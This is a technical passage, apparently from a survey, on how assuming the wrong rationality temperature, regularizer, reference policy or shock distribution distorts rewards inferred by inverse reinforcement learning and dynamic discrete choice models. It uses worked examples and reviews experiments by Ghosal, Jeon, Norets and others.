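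A wrong regularizer generally distorts the inferred reward by an amount that depends on the observed probabilities, which change with the environment. No single substitute reward then explains the person's behavior in every environment, so a reward that fits perfectly in one can lead to wrong predictions in another.

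## Simulations with the wrong temperature and little data

According to the theorems, a learner with unlimited data and the right kind of behavior model can assume any $\hat\beta$ and still rank all policies correctly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations that seem to contradict this. It finds that overestimating a person's rationality can have "dire effects" on reward learning, while underestimating it does little harm. The simulated learners had very little data and considered only rewards of one fixed size.

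### Five queries in a gridworld

In these simulations, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors until it reaches a goal in the bottom right corner. A reward function is a vector of four numbers, one for each color. The learner considers 1,000 such vectors spread over the unit sphere (so each has length 1) and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

A simulated person gives the learner one of three types of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers the agent. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two trajectories. In a stop, the person watches a planned trajectory and chooses when to end it. After the person answers five queries, the learner plans for the posterior mean reward, the average of the candidate rewards weighted by their probabilities.

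Ghosal and colleagues score the resulting plan by its normalized regret under the true reward. This regret is 0 for an optimal plan and 1 for a plan no better than acting at random.

The simulations compare three learners. The default learner uses $\hat\beta = 1$, the oracle uses the true $\beta$, and the fitted learner uses an estimate of $\beta$ made beforehand from feedback on known rewards. Papers commonly use the default of 1, often by leaving $\beta$ out of the formula. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), for example, treats $\beta$ as unknown but fixes it at 1 during learning.

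When the person was very noisy, so that the default learner's assumed value of 1 was too high, the default learner had much higher regret than the fitted learner, which nearly matched the oracle. When the person was more consistent than the default learner assumed, all three learners had similar regret.

An appendix repeats the comparison using the squared distance between the inferred and true reward vectors. By this measure, underestimating $\beta$ does increase the error. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this may be because the inferred reward differs from the true one by a constant that doesn't affect behavior. Averaging could also explain the increase, because a learner with a low $\hat\beta$ stays uncertain, and the average of many different unit vectors is short. A posterior mean that points in exactly the right direction but has a length of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. It still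 leads to the same plan as the true reward if the colors are the only source of reward.

We can also see why a very low $\hat\beta$ need not ruin the plan. Let $\phi(c)$ count the steps that option $c$ spends on each color, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average count over the options in a query. For comparisons and stops, expanding the posterior for small $\hat\beta$, with all directions equally likely beforehand, gives

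$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\text{data}] \approx \frac{\hat\beta}{4}\sum_{\text{queries}}\big(\phi(c)-\bar\phi\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the reward vector. The learner simply adds up which colors the person chose more often than average. Halving $\hat\beta$ halves the length of this vector but leaves its direction alone, so the plan stays the same. Only at exactly zero does the learner ignore the data.

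### Three propositions about overconfidence

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain the asymmetry.

The first proposition is false as stated. According to it, if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward maximizes the likelihood of their choices for any $\hat\beta$, so underestimating an optimal person's rationality would be safe. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability, a sum that also depends on the reward.

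Suppose a person faces two independent choices, where the better option's reward is higher by 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, and always picks the better option. Among rewards of length 1, the most likely pair of gaps is (0.71, 0.71) for every positive $\hat\beta$, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two choices. The true reward is therefore not the most likely one, but it always gives an optimal choice at least the probability it would have under random choice, so a perfect demonstrator never provides strong evidence against it.

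According to the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ rises. At $\hat\beta = 0$, every reward explains a choice equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. As $\hat\beta$ grows without limit, the learner rules out every reward under which the chosen option wasn't the best. The proof covers only these two extremes, and confidence need not rise steadily between them. If the chosen option is best under every candidate reward, but by different margins, the learner is least certain at both extremes and more certain in the middle.

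Third, a learner that assumes a person is very consistent can nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by $d$, the learner's model gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\beta d}$ under the true reward. For $d = 1$, this limit is 0.37 at $\hat\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 at $\hat\beta = 10$.

But overconfidence doesn't always make the plan worse. Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, one favoring X over Y by 1 and the other favoring Y over X by 1. The person prefers X but happens to choose Y three times out of five. The learner then plans for Y at any positive $\hat\beta$. Raising $\hat\beta$ from 0.5 to 5 increases its confidence in the wrong reward from 62 to 99 percent, but the plan stays the same. Changing $\hat\beta$ affects the regret only if it changes the direction of the posterior mean, which can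 happen when the candidates are more varied.

### Why a fixed length makes the temperature matter

If the person has $\beta = 1$ in the same two choices, with true reward gaps of (0.6, 0.8), they pick the better option 65 percent of the time in the first choice and 69 percent in the second. A learner with unlimited data estimates these percentages exactly.

If the inferred rewards can be any size, a wrong $\hat\beta$ only rescales the gaps. They become (0.12, 0.16) at $\hat\beta = 5$ and (3, 4) at $\hat\beta = 0.2$.

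If the learner is restricted to rewards of length 1, as in the gridworld, the true reward is still a candidate because it has length 1, but neither rescaled copy is. The learner therefore picks the best-fitting reward on the unit circle.

| Assumed $\hat\beta$ | Best-fitting gaps of length 1 | Angle from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.61, 0.79) | 0.6° |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0° |
| 2 | (0.53, 0.85) | 5° |
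| 5 | (0.17, 0.99) | 27° |

At $\hat\beta = 5$, the true gaps predict that the person will be right 95 and 98 percent of the time, far more often than they are. Shrinking both gaps would fit the behavior better, but the reward vector's length is fixed. Each mistake lowers the log-likelihood roughly in proportion to the gap, so the best fit makes the first gap nearly zero and puts almost all the length into the second, where the person errs a little less often. If $\hat\beta$ rises further, the inferred reward approaches (0, 1).

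At $\hat\beta = 0.2$, no reward of length 1 predicts more than 55 percent correct choices, so the learner can't match how consistent the person is. It does best by pointing the reward in the direction that raises both predictions. The components of that direction are nearly proportional to how far each percentage exceeds 50. This gives a ratio of about 15 to 19, close to the true ratio of 0.6 to 0.8.

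Both learners still identify the better option in each of the original choices, but their choices differ when an app has to trade one gain against the other. Suppose the app can deliver the first gain three times, for a true value of 1.8, or the second gain twice, for a true value of 1.6. The learner with $\hat\beta = 0.2$ infers values of 1.83 and 1.59 and chooses correctly, while the learner with $\hat\beta = 5$ infers 0.50 and 1.97 and chooses the second option, which is worth less.

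The theorem and the simulation don't conflict, because Skalse and Abate require that the learner's model can reproduce the observed policy, and a model restricted to unit-length rewards usually can't when $\hat\beta$ is wrong. The learner needs to vary the reward's length to compensate for an error in $\hat\beta$, so fixing the length does more than remove an ambiguity.

Villin and colleagues impose a maximum length, which is less restrictive than a fixed length because a learner that overestimates $\beta$ can still compensate with a shorter vector. In the example, a learner with a maximum length of 1 and $\hat\beta = 5$ would find (0.12, 0.16) and get every trade-off right.

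#### A second departure in the demonstration formula

In Ghosal and colleagues' paper, the formulas for comparisons and stops depend only on $\beta$ times the reward, so a wrong $\hat\beta$ just rescales the inferred reward. The formula for demonstrations is different. It is a softmax of $\beta Q_{\text{soft}}$, but its soft value gives the entropy bonus a weight of 1, while the MCE model uses $1/\beta$, so the two agree only at $\beta = 1$.

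With this formula, a wrong $\hat\beta$ can reverse a preference even if the learner considers rewards of every size. Suppose the traveler again chooses between a station with one train, worth 0.5, and a station with ten trains, each worth 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the traveler chooses the second station 57 percent of the time. A learner with $\hat\beta = 1$ would expect 91 percent from a traveler who values all the trains equally, so it infers that the single train is worth 2.0 more than each of the others.

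The weight of 1 may be an error in the printed formula that the experiments didn't share. If they used the usual weight, demonstrations follow the ordinary MCE model and only the fixed length prevents rescaling. Either way, Ghosal and colleagues also found the asymmetry for comparisons and stops, which don't have this problem.

### How little data adds to the problem

When data are scarce, a wrong temperature can cause errors even in a learner that allows rewards of any length, because its prior has a scale. A Bayesian learner whose $\hat\beta$ is five times too high makes the same inferences as one with the correct $\beta$ and a prior under which preferences are five times as strong. Enough data will correct such an error in the prior, but five queries may be too few.

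Suppose a person with $\beta = 1$ faces two kinds of choice with true gaps of 0.2 and 1. The learner has data on three choices of the first kind, and the person happened to pick the better option every time. It also has data on 300 choices of the second kind, and the person picked the better option in 219 of them. Its prior for each gap is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the most probable gaps.

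| Assumed $\hat\beta$ | First gap | Second gap | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 3.56 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.1 |
| Truth | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The learner with $\hat\beta = 5$ infers a preference three times as strong from three lucky choices as from 300 choices of the other kind. It assumes that people hardly ever err, so three consistent choices suggest a large gap, while 81 mistakes among the 300 suggest a tiny one. The learner with $\hat\beta = 0.2$ gives little weight to the short streak. Even the learner with the correct $\hat\beta$ does badly, because the streak was misleading. If the learners saw many more choices of both kinds, all three ratios would approach 0.2.

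With a fixed length, by contrast, the error remains however much data the learner collects. Ghosal and colleagues' learners had both a fixed length and only five queries, so their results don't show how much of the error came from each.

### Is it always safer to assume too little rationality?

Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone who can't estimate $\beta$ accurately to err on the low side. The fixed-length model gives this advice some support but also has exceptions to it.

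Suppose the true gaps are 0.1 and 0.995, which again have a combined length of 1, and the person is very consistent, with $\beta = 10$. They choose correctly 73 percent of the time in the first choice and almost always in the second. A learner with $\hat\beta = 1$ and unlimited data infers gaps of (0.41, 0.91), which are 19 degrees from the true gaps. At this $\hat\beta$, no reward of length 1 predicts more than 73 percent correct choices for either choice, so the learner can't represent how much stronger the second preference is. If the person instead has $\beta = 1$ and the learner assumes 10, the error is only 5 degrees. Overestimating $\beta$ pushes the inferred reward toward the choice with the fewest mistakes, and the true reward already lies close to that direction.

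Underestimation is therefore safest when the demonstrator is noisy and can do more harm when the demonstrator is an expert whose preferences differ greatly in strength.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method approximates a posterior over optimal action values for a Boltzmann-rational expert. They chose four values of $\beta$ that produced behavior ranging from random to optimal in gridworlds. They then trained the method on every combination of true and assumed $\beta$, using 30 random seeds and 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations.

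Slightly underestimating $\beta$ was again better than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed less rationality than the expert had. This method uses a normal prior instead of a fixed length, so the asymmetry isn't limited to the unit sphere.

This experiment measured how much probability the learner gave the truly optimal action, compared with the demonstrator, and not the error in the inferred reward. It also needs explaining why underestimating $\beta$ worked better than using the correct value. Bajgar and colleagues generally draw their gridworld rewards from the same distribution that the learner uses as its prior, and an exact Bayesian learner with the right prior can't raise its expected reward by misstating $\beta$. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the measure or from the approximations in the method, and it might not carry over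 to the quality of the plan.

Other recent experiments vary the temperature without testing the asymmetry. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, raising the temperature of simulated preference labels from 1 to 1.1 had no effect on the final return, and raising it to 2 lowered the return. But noisier labels contain less information even for a learner that knows how noisy they are, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of assuming the wrong temperature.

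*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies IRL to the actions of language models before and after they reason, and repeats the analysis with several values of $\hat\beta$. The size of the inferred values changed with $\hat\beta$, as the rescaling result predicts. The main finding, that the gap between the models' beliefs and actions shrank after reasoning, did not change. Without a known true reward, the experiment can't show which $\hat\beta$ was most accurate.

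### When the demonstrator is biased as well as noisy

Real people also make systematic errors, which no value of $\beta$ describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases, using definitions from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). A myopic person discounts future rewards too heavily. A person with extremal bias pays too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience. An optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a pessimist overestimates the probability of bad ones. Each simulated person computes action values with one of these biases and then chooses with $\beta = 1$.

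For demonstrations with myopia or extremal bias, the fitted learner had lower regret than the default learner, although an oracle that knew the exact bias often did much better than both. When a person had both biases at moderate strength, average regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner and 0.05 for the oracle. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the default learner clearly did worst, but the difference between the other two could be due to chance. Fitting also helped with both biases in a driving simulator, where rewards depended on crashes and lane choice. Fitting made no real difference for optimism.

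Myopia can look a lot like noise. Suppose our commuter has $\beta = 1$ and discounts by 0.5 per step instead of the 0.9 that the learner assumes. At home, the connection is then better than the direct train by 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the commuter takes it on 62 percent of mornings instead of 71 percent. A Boltzmann-rational person with a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta = 0.56$ would take it equally often. The match is exact for any choice between payoffs one step away, but not when the payoffs arrive at different times.

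Optimism causes confident mistakes instead. Suppose a gamble pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option pays 1. In the paper's model, an optimist of strength 1 believes the gamble succeeds 83 percent of the time and so chooses it 82 percent of the time. Given the true reward, any positive $\hat\beta$ predicts that the person will choose the gamble less than half the time. The best fit is therefore $\hat\beta = 0$, and a learner using that value would learn nothing. In choices without risk, the same person behaves like someone with $\beta = 1$. A $\hat\beta$ estimated for one reward may therefore be useless for another, and Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting $\hat\beta$ varied more between rewards under optimism than under myopia.

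With a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted learner did worse than the oracle even though the softmax model fit the myopic person's behavior almost perfectly and the best $\hat\beta$ hardly varied. A person this myopic barely reacts to differences in later rewards, so all the candidate rewards explained the behavior about equally well, and the learner had almost no evidence to tell them apart. The same problem arose under very strong optimism or pessimism, where all the candidates explained the behavior equally badly.

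Lowering the assumed $\hat\beta$ helps with some biases even without fitting it. Ghosal and colleagues found that, for myopic demonstrations, the default learner trailed the fitted one by less when they lowered its $\hat\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 and by more when they raised it to 5. This complicates an earlier result by Chan and colleagues, who modeled people with various biases as Boltzmann-rational with $\hat\beta = 10$. They found that this wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves harmed a learner that modeled them correctly. But a $\hat\beta$ of 10 assumes that people rarely make mistakes, so some of the harm may come from assuming too much consistency rather than from ignoring the type of bias.

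In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) deliberately lower $\hat\beta$, but only for comparisons likely to reflect a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. A language model estimates the probability of such bias in each comparison, and the higher the estimate, the closer $\hat\beta$ is to zero. In their standard test, three quarters of the simulated preferences favored the biased answer. Models trained with the adjusted $\hat\beta$ chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without the adjustment.

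The adjustment works mostly by giving less weight to suspect comparisons. If the chosen answer is ahead by $\Delta$ under the current reward, maximum likelihood increases the gap with a gradient of $\hat\beta/(1+e^{\hat\beta\Delta})$. When the current reward favors the rejected answer by 3, the gradient is 0.95 at $\hat\beta = 1$ but only 0.06 at $\hat\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\hat\beta$ isn't quite the same as lowering the comparison's weight, though. When the reward already favors the chosen answer by 5, the gradient is larger at the lower $\hat\beta$, 0.04 against 0.01, because a larger gap would still make a noisy person's choice noticeably more likely.

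### Asking the wrong questions

A learner that can choose among types of feedback also needs $\hat\beta$ to decide what to ask. In Ghosal and colleagues' active-learning experiments, the learner asks the question it expects to be most informative about the reward. In the main experiment, the simulated person is nearly random in demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$), very reliable in comparisons ($\beta = 10$), and in between for stops ($\beta = 1$). The default learner assumes $\hat\beta = 1$ for all three.

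Suppose the learner wants to know which of two equally likely options a person prefers, and the difference in reward is 1. At $\beta = 1$, one choice provides 0.16 bits of information, so the default learner asks for a demonstration that contains 25 such choices instead of a single comparison, even though demonstrations are what the person is worst at. At the true values of $\beta$, the whole demonstration provides at most 0.05 bits, while the comparison provides almost a full bit.

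Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses of $\hat\beta$ separately by giving the learner the correct values only for choosing questions, only for interpreting answers, for both, or for neither. The correct values mattered most for choosing questions. Once the learner asked for comparisons, the default of 1 underestimated the person's reliability, but this did little harm when it interpreted the answers.

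The priorities changed when the learner assumed $\hat\beta = 10$ for every feedback type and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations with either set of values, but with the wrong set it treated the answers as far more reliable than they were. In a third experiment, where the learner overestimated the reliability of every type and comparisons were the most reliable, both uses of $\hat\beta$ mattered.

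The best type of feedback to request also depends on $\beta$, even when a person is equally reliable in all types. Demonstrations were the most informative for highly rational people, and comparisons were the most informative for noisy ones. A demonstrator can choose among many actions, and a noisy one often picks something that reveals little about the reward. In a comparison, the learner can limit the choice to two options that are both informative. This counts against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and then refining the reward with comparisons. Comparisons can also avoid some biases entirely, because an optimist who misjudges what will happen next can still say which of two completed trajectories was better.

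Errors in $\hat\beta$ don't always lead to bad questions. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that selects both the conversation to ask about and the teacher to ask. In one simulation, the learner added a random amount between 0 and $\delta$ to each rationality parameter when making these selections, and its performance remained stable with $\delta$ set to 1, 2 or 3. But because the errors all came from the same range, the best teachers may have stayed near the top of the list. By contrast, the default in Ghosal and colleagues' main experiment ignored a hundredfold difference in reliability between comparisons and demonstrations, which was the reason to prefer comparisons.

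## Experiments and econometric studies that change the regularizer or reference policy

To test the effect of a wrong regularizer or reference policy, an experimenter needs a known true reward, a demonstrator that acts on it in a known way, and a learner that assumes the demonstrator acts differently. The experimenter must compare the inferred reward with the true one, not just compare the policies, because a learner with the wrong model can still match the behavior perfectly. The machine learning experiments below meet only some of these conditions. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s, and their work gives a better idea of how large the errors can be.

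### A uniform and a Gaussian reference policy

Chen and colleagues tested how the assumed reference policy affects their own IRL method. The method starts with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into actions like the expert's. In the process it learns the gradient of $\log\pi(a|s)$, the direction in which to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. Taking the gradient of the optimal policy's formula gives

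$$\tfrac{1}{\hat\alpha}\nabla_a \hat Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \nabla_a\log\pi(a|s) - \nabla_a\log\hat\mu(a|s).$$

The learner subtracts the gradient of the assumed reference policy $\hat\mu$ to get the slope of the action value, then infers the reward from the values. The correction is zero for a uniform $\hat\mu$ and grows with distance from the mean for a Gaussian $\hat\mu$.

The experiment used three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The experts were policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a Shannon entropy bonus to the reward. Chen and colleagues chose these tasks because they knew which policies had generated the demonstrations, which they could not verify for their robot manipulation datasets. One learner assumed a uniform reference policy over the allowed actions, and the other assumed a Gaussian whose mean and spread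 depended on the state. The mean and spread came from an SAC network that they froze before learning began and never fitted to the demonstrations. Both learners had the same demonstrations and training settings.

The table shows the average return per episode, with the standard deviation and the share of the expert's return.

| Task | Uniform $\hat\mu$ | Gaussian $\hat\mu$ | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
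| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 (90%) | 208 ± 7 (66%) | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 ± 53 (84%) | 4,722 ± 230 (81%) | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 ± 210 (83%) | 3,868 ± 80 (94%) | 4,098 |

The uniform reference did better than the Gaussian on Swimmer and Walker2d but worse on Hopper. If these results are averages of five runs, like the paper's other results, the differences on Swimmer and Hopper are too large to attribute to chance, but the difference on Walker2d could be due to chance.

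Chen and colleagues do not say which reference policy was correct, but it was probably close to uniform for the SAC experts, because an agent with a Shannon entropy bonus has a uniform reference policy. The uniform learner's assumption should therefore be nearly right, while the Gaussian learner assumes a reference policy that the expert doesn't have. By the formula for a wrong reference policy, the Gaussian learner should infer an extra reward of $-\hat\alpha\log\hat\mu$, which spuriously favors actions that the frozen network would rarely take. The Swimmer result fits this prediction, but the Hopper result goes in the opposite direction.

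One possible reason is that the return measures only how good the learned behavior is. A reward can misrank most policies and still lead to a high return, and a spurious bonus might help the robot learn. The learner in this method also uses the reference policy $\hat\mu$ to sample actions when it estimates the soft values, so changing $\hat\mu$ changes which actions it examines. This could help or hurt whether or not the expert has the assumed habit.

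In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. Across six tasks, the correlation averaged 0.77 and the rank correlation 0.85. They did not report these figures for the two reference policies. Doing so would come closer to measuring the error in the reward, although potential shaping can lower a correlation without making the reward wrong.

### Experiments with several regularizers

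Jeon and colleagues trained learners with five regularizers: Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy, and three based on an exponential, a cosine and a sine. In a four-armed bandit, they compared each learned reward with a "ground truth" that they computed from the expert's probabilities using the learner's own regularizer. Each learner therefore had a different target, and no learner could have the wrong regularizer.

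The Shannon and quadratic targets are the rewards worked out earlier for this bandit. The table adds the other three targets and shows how much each target rises from one action to the other at a strength of 1. The column headings give the expert's probabilities for the two actions.

| Regularizer | From 0.1 to 0.2 | From 0.2 to 0.3 | From 0.3 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
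| Sine | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Tsallis (quadratic) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Cosine | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

With Shannon entropy, the target reward separates the worst action from the others, while with the cosine regularizer, the largest gap in reward is between the best and second-best actions. The STARC distance from the Shannon target is 0.10 for the quadratic target and 0.18 for the cosine target. Jeon and colleagues' learners recovered all five targets, but at most one of these rewards could describe what the expert wanted.

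Their next environment is a continuous map with three goals, where the agent moves in one of eight directions. The expert heads for each goal with a probability that falls with the fourth power of its distance. This rule involves no reward, so the learned rewards can't be compared with a true one. Jeon and colleagues instead trained new agents on the learned rewards and measured how closely they matched the expert. Rewards learned at regularization strengths of 5 and 10 produced closer matches than those learned at 1. The expert has no true strength either, so this result reflects how well training works at each strength and can't show which strength is correct.

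On the MuJoCo robots, learners with Tsallis regularizers and with Shannon entropy all reached the expert's score on three of four tasks. The quadratic regularizer usually brought the learner's policy closest to the expert's, even by the Shannon measure of closeness. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to its heavier penalty on small differences between the two policies. But when they trained new agents on the learned rewards, the agents did not properly converge to the expert's behavior. Good imitation during training therefore did not guarantee a usable reward, even setting aside whether the regularizer was right.

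Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a variant that updates the reward in small, controlled steps. They tested it with the same five regularizers, and some of their experiments pair an expert with a learner that assumes a different regularizer. In their bandits, which have 100 to 10,000 actions, the expert's policy is a softmax of randomly chosen numbers. This is the policy of a Shannon agent with $\alpha = 1$ and those numbers as its rewards, so four of the five learners have the wrong regularizer.

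Han and colleagues knew the true rewards but measured only how far the learned policy was from the expert's. With 100 actions, their method's distance was 2.28 under Shannon entropy and 0.11 under Tsallis entropy. The measure of distance also changed with the regularizer, so these numbers are on different scales and don't show which learner did better.

They did not measure the reward error, but we can estimate it. Suppose the expert's true rewards are drawn from a standard normal distribution and a quadratic learner knows the expert's policy exactly. The learner infers rewards proportional to the action probabilities, which are themselves proportional to the exponentials of the true rewards. With many actions, the correlation between the true and inferred rewards is 0.76, which corresponds to a STARC distance of 0.34. The learner exaggerates the differences among good actions. The gap it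 infers between actions with true rewards of 2 and 1 is 7.4 times as large as the gap it infers between actions with true rewards of 0 and −1. Even with these errors, the learner's policy could match the expert's perfectly.

In another experiment, an SAC expert started in the middle of a plane and headed for one of four goals. The learners assumed Tsallis regularizers ranging from Shannon entropy to the quadratic regularizer. They divided their trips almost evenly among the goals, with an entropy of about 1.38 (the maximum is 1.386). The mismatch therefore made hardly any difference to the imitation, but Han and colleagues did not measure the error in the reward here either.

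They also added Gaussian noise to MuJoCo demonstrations, which creates another mismatch between the assumed and actual behavior. The Tsallis learner scored higher than the Shannon learner on all four tasks with slight noise, but the Shannon learner scored higher on three of the four with strong noise. All eight differences were smaller than one standard deviation, so the choice of regularizer had no clear effect on the score.

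### Regularizers as random shocks to utility

Economists usually explain noisy choice with unobserved shocks instead of a regularizer. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each action has a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ that the person sees before choosing but the researcher never sees. The person takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, so the choices look random to the researcher even though the person makes no mistakes.

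To find the regularizer that matches a given distribution of shocks, consider the expected value of the best action in a state:

$$W(Q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\big(Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big].$$

Raising $Q(a)$ slightly raises $W$ in proportion to how often the person chooses $a$, so the slopes of $W$ are the choice probabilities. As an average of maxima, $W$ is also convex, and any such convex function can be written in the form

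$$W(Q) = \max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \Omega(\pi)\Big],$$

where $\Omega$ is its convex conjugate. This is the problem that a regularized agent solves in each state, with the strength absorbed into $\Omega$. The person with shocks therefore chooses each action as often as the agent with this regularizer.

For independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale $\alpha$, $W$ is the soft value of an MCE agent, so $\Omega$ is $\alpha$ times negative Shannon entropy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that maximum-entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks are therefore the same mathematical model, despite their different motivations.

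Other regularizers correspond to other shock distributions. In a choice between two actions, the quadratic agent takes the better one with probability $\frac12 + \Delta/2\alpha$ when it is better by $\Delta \le \alpha$. A person whose two shocks differ by an amount uniformly distributed between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ chooses with the same probabilities. This explains why the quadratic agent never takes an action more than $\alpha$ worse, because the shocks never differ by enough to make up the gap.

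A reference policy $\mu$ corresponds to adding $\alpha\log\mu(a)$ to the mean of the Gumbel shock for each action $a$. Assuming the wrong temperature is therefore equivalent to assuming the wrong scale for the shock distribution, while a wrong reference policy gives it the wrong means and a wrong regularizer gives it the wrong shape.

The shock model also changes what the penalty means. $W$ includes the shock from the chosen action, so $-\Omega(\pi)$ is the average value of that shock. The entropy bonus is then a real benefit that the person gets from choosing according to the mood or circumstances of the day. Suppose two train routes are equally good on average and the difference between their shocks is uniform between −2 and 2 euros. A commuter who chooses freely gains an average of 0.50 euros per trip compared with always taking the same route. If an app treats the variation as error and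 books the same route every day, the commuter loses this gain.

### When the assumed shocks are wrong

Most economists who estimate such models assume Gumbel shocks, largely because the formulas are convenient. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of a manager who decided when to replace bus engines. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and a new engine resets the mileage but is expensive. An economist infers these costs from the manager's decisions and then predicts what would happen under different conditions, such as cheaper engines, which is called a counterfactual.

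Norets and Tang reanalyzed this model without assuming a distribution for the shocks. According to the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), they found that assumptions about the shocks can considerably change the estimated payoffs but had no noticeable effect on the counterfactual choice probabilities. By contrast, in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022), Norets and Shimizu found that the standard model gave misleading results, especially for counterfactuals, in simulations where the shocks were not Gumbel. Their simulations used a model of sick workers who decide whether to see a doctor and whether to stay home. Their alternative, a flexible mixture of Gumbel distributions, gave reliable results.

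A small example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the connecting train is worth 1.60 euros more to a commuter than the direct one, and the difference between the shocks is uniform between −2 and 2 euros. The learner observes many choices with no surcharge for the connection and many with a surcharge of 0.60 euros. It assumes Gumbel shocks and estimates their scale and the connection's extra value. It can fit both sets of choices exactly with a scale of 0.55 and an extra value of 1.20 euros.

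| Surcharge (euros) | True share taking the connection | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (observed) | 90% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| 0.60 (observed) | 75% | 75% |
| 1.60 | 50% | 32% |
| 2.60 | 25% | 7% |

The learner underestimates the value of the connection by a quarter. It still predicts behavior well at a surcharge between the two it has observed, but poorly at much higher surcharges. An economist who tested only small price changes would find, like Norets and Tang, that assuming the wrong shock distribution distorts the inferred payoffs but not the predictions. Testing large changes would show that the predictions are wrong too.

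An app that books trains for the commuter uses the inferred payoff. At a surcharge of 1.40 euros, the connection is still 0.20 euros better on average than the direct train, but the app books the direct train because it estimates that the connection is 0.20 euros worse. In earlier one-step examples, a learner with the wrong regularizer still found the best action because it had observed that same choice. Here the learner has never observed the commuter's choices at this price, so it has to extrapolate.

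With three or more options, the standard model also assumes that the shocks to different options are independent. The traveler in the earlier example can take one train, worth 1, at the first station or any of ten trains, each worth 0.5, at the second. In the shock model, the second station gets a bonus of $\log 10$ because the traveler can pick whichever train suits best that day, which requires each train to have its own shock. If the ten trains are nearly identical and their shocks are always the same, the bonus disappears, and the traveler goes to the first station 62 percent of the time. A learner that assumes independent shocks still counts the bonus, so it infers that the single train is better than each of the others by 2.80, when the true difference is 0.5.

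Norets and Shimizu also prove that, for fixed payoffs, the choice probabilities and values change at most in proportion to the change in the distribution of the shocks, where changes in the tails count for more. The factor of proportionality depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and can be large. An error in the value of a single period can grow to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its size when it recurs in every period. In their version of the bus model, $\gamma$ is 0.999, so the multiplier is 1,000. The theorem doesn't limit the error in payoffs inferred from behavior, because very different payoffs can lead to nearly identical behavior, as Skalse and Abate found.

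### Finding the range of possible answers

Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, give a method for calculating how much a conclusion depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks. The researcher starts with the usual distribution and considers every other distribution within a chosen statistical distance of it. The method finds the smallest and largest counterfactuals these distributions can produce while the rest of the model stays the same and still fits the data. Christensen and Connault reduce this search over infinitely many distributions to a convex optimization with only a few variables.

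In an earlier version of their paper, Christensen and Connault (2019) explain that a researcher may use a wrong distribution twice in a counterfactual, first to infer payoffs from behavior and then to predict behavior from those payoffs. If nothing else changes between the two steps, the errors cancel, as they do for an app that imitates a commuter. They may not cancel after a large change in prices or rules. Christensen and Connault warn that counterfactual choice probabilities can be especially sensitive because they depend on the tails of the distribution, which the data may not cover. Some counterfactuals depend only on the inferred payoffs, so there is no second error to cancel the first. The same is true for an app that plans for the inferred reward.

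For example, suppose a person chooses X over Y 73 percent of the time. If the shocks are Gumbel with scale 1, X's reward must be 1 higher than Y's. Now let the difference between the shocks follow any distribution within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the assumed one. A researcher would need several hundred direct observations of the shocks to detect a difference this small, and nobody can observe them that way. The table shows which preferences for X are then possible. The last column rules out a habit by requiring the shocks to favor X and Y equally often.

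| Share choosing X | Gumbel shocks | Any nearby distribution | Nearby distributions without a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.69 to 1.33 | 0.76 to 1.27 |
| 52% | 0.08 | −0.20 to 0.36 | always positive |

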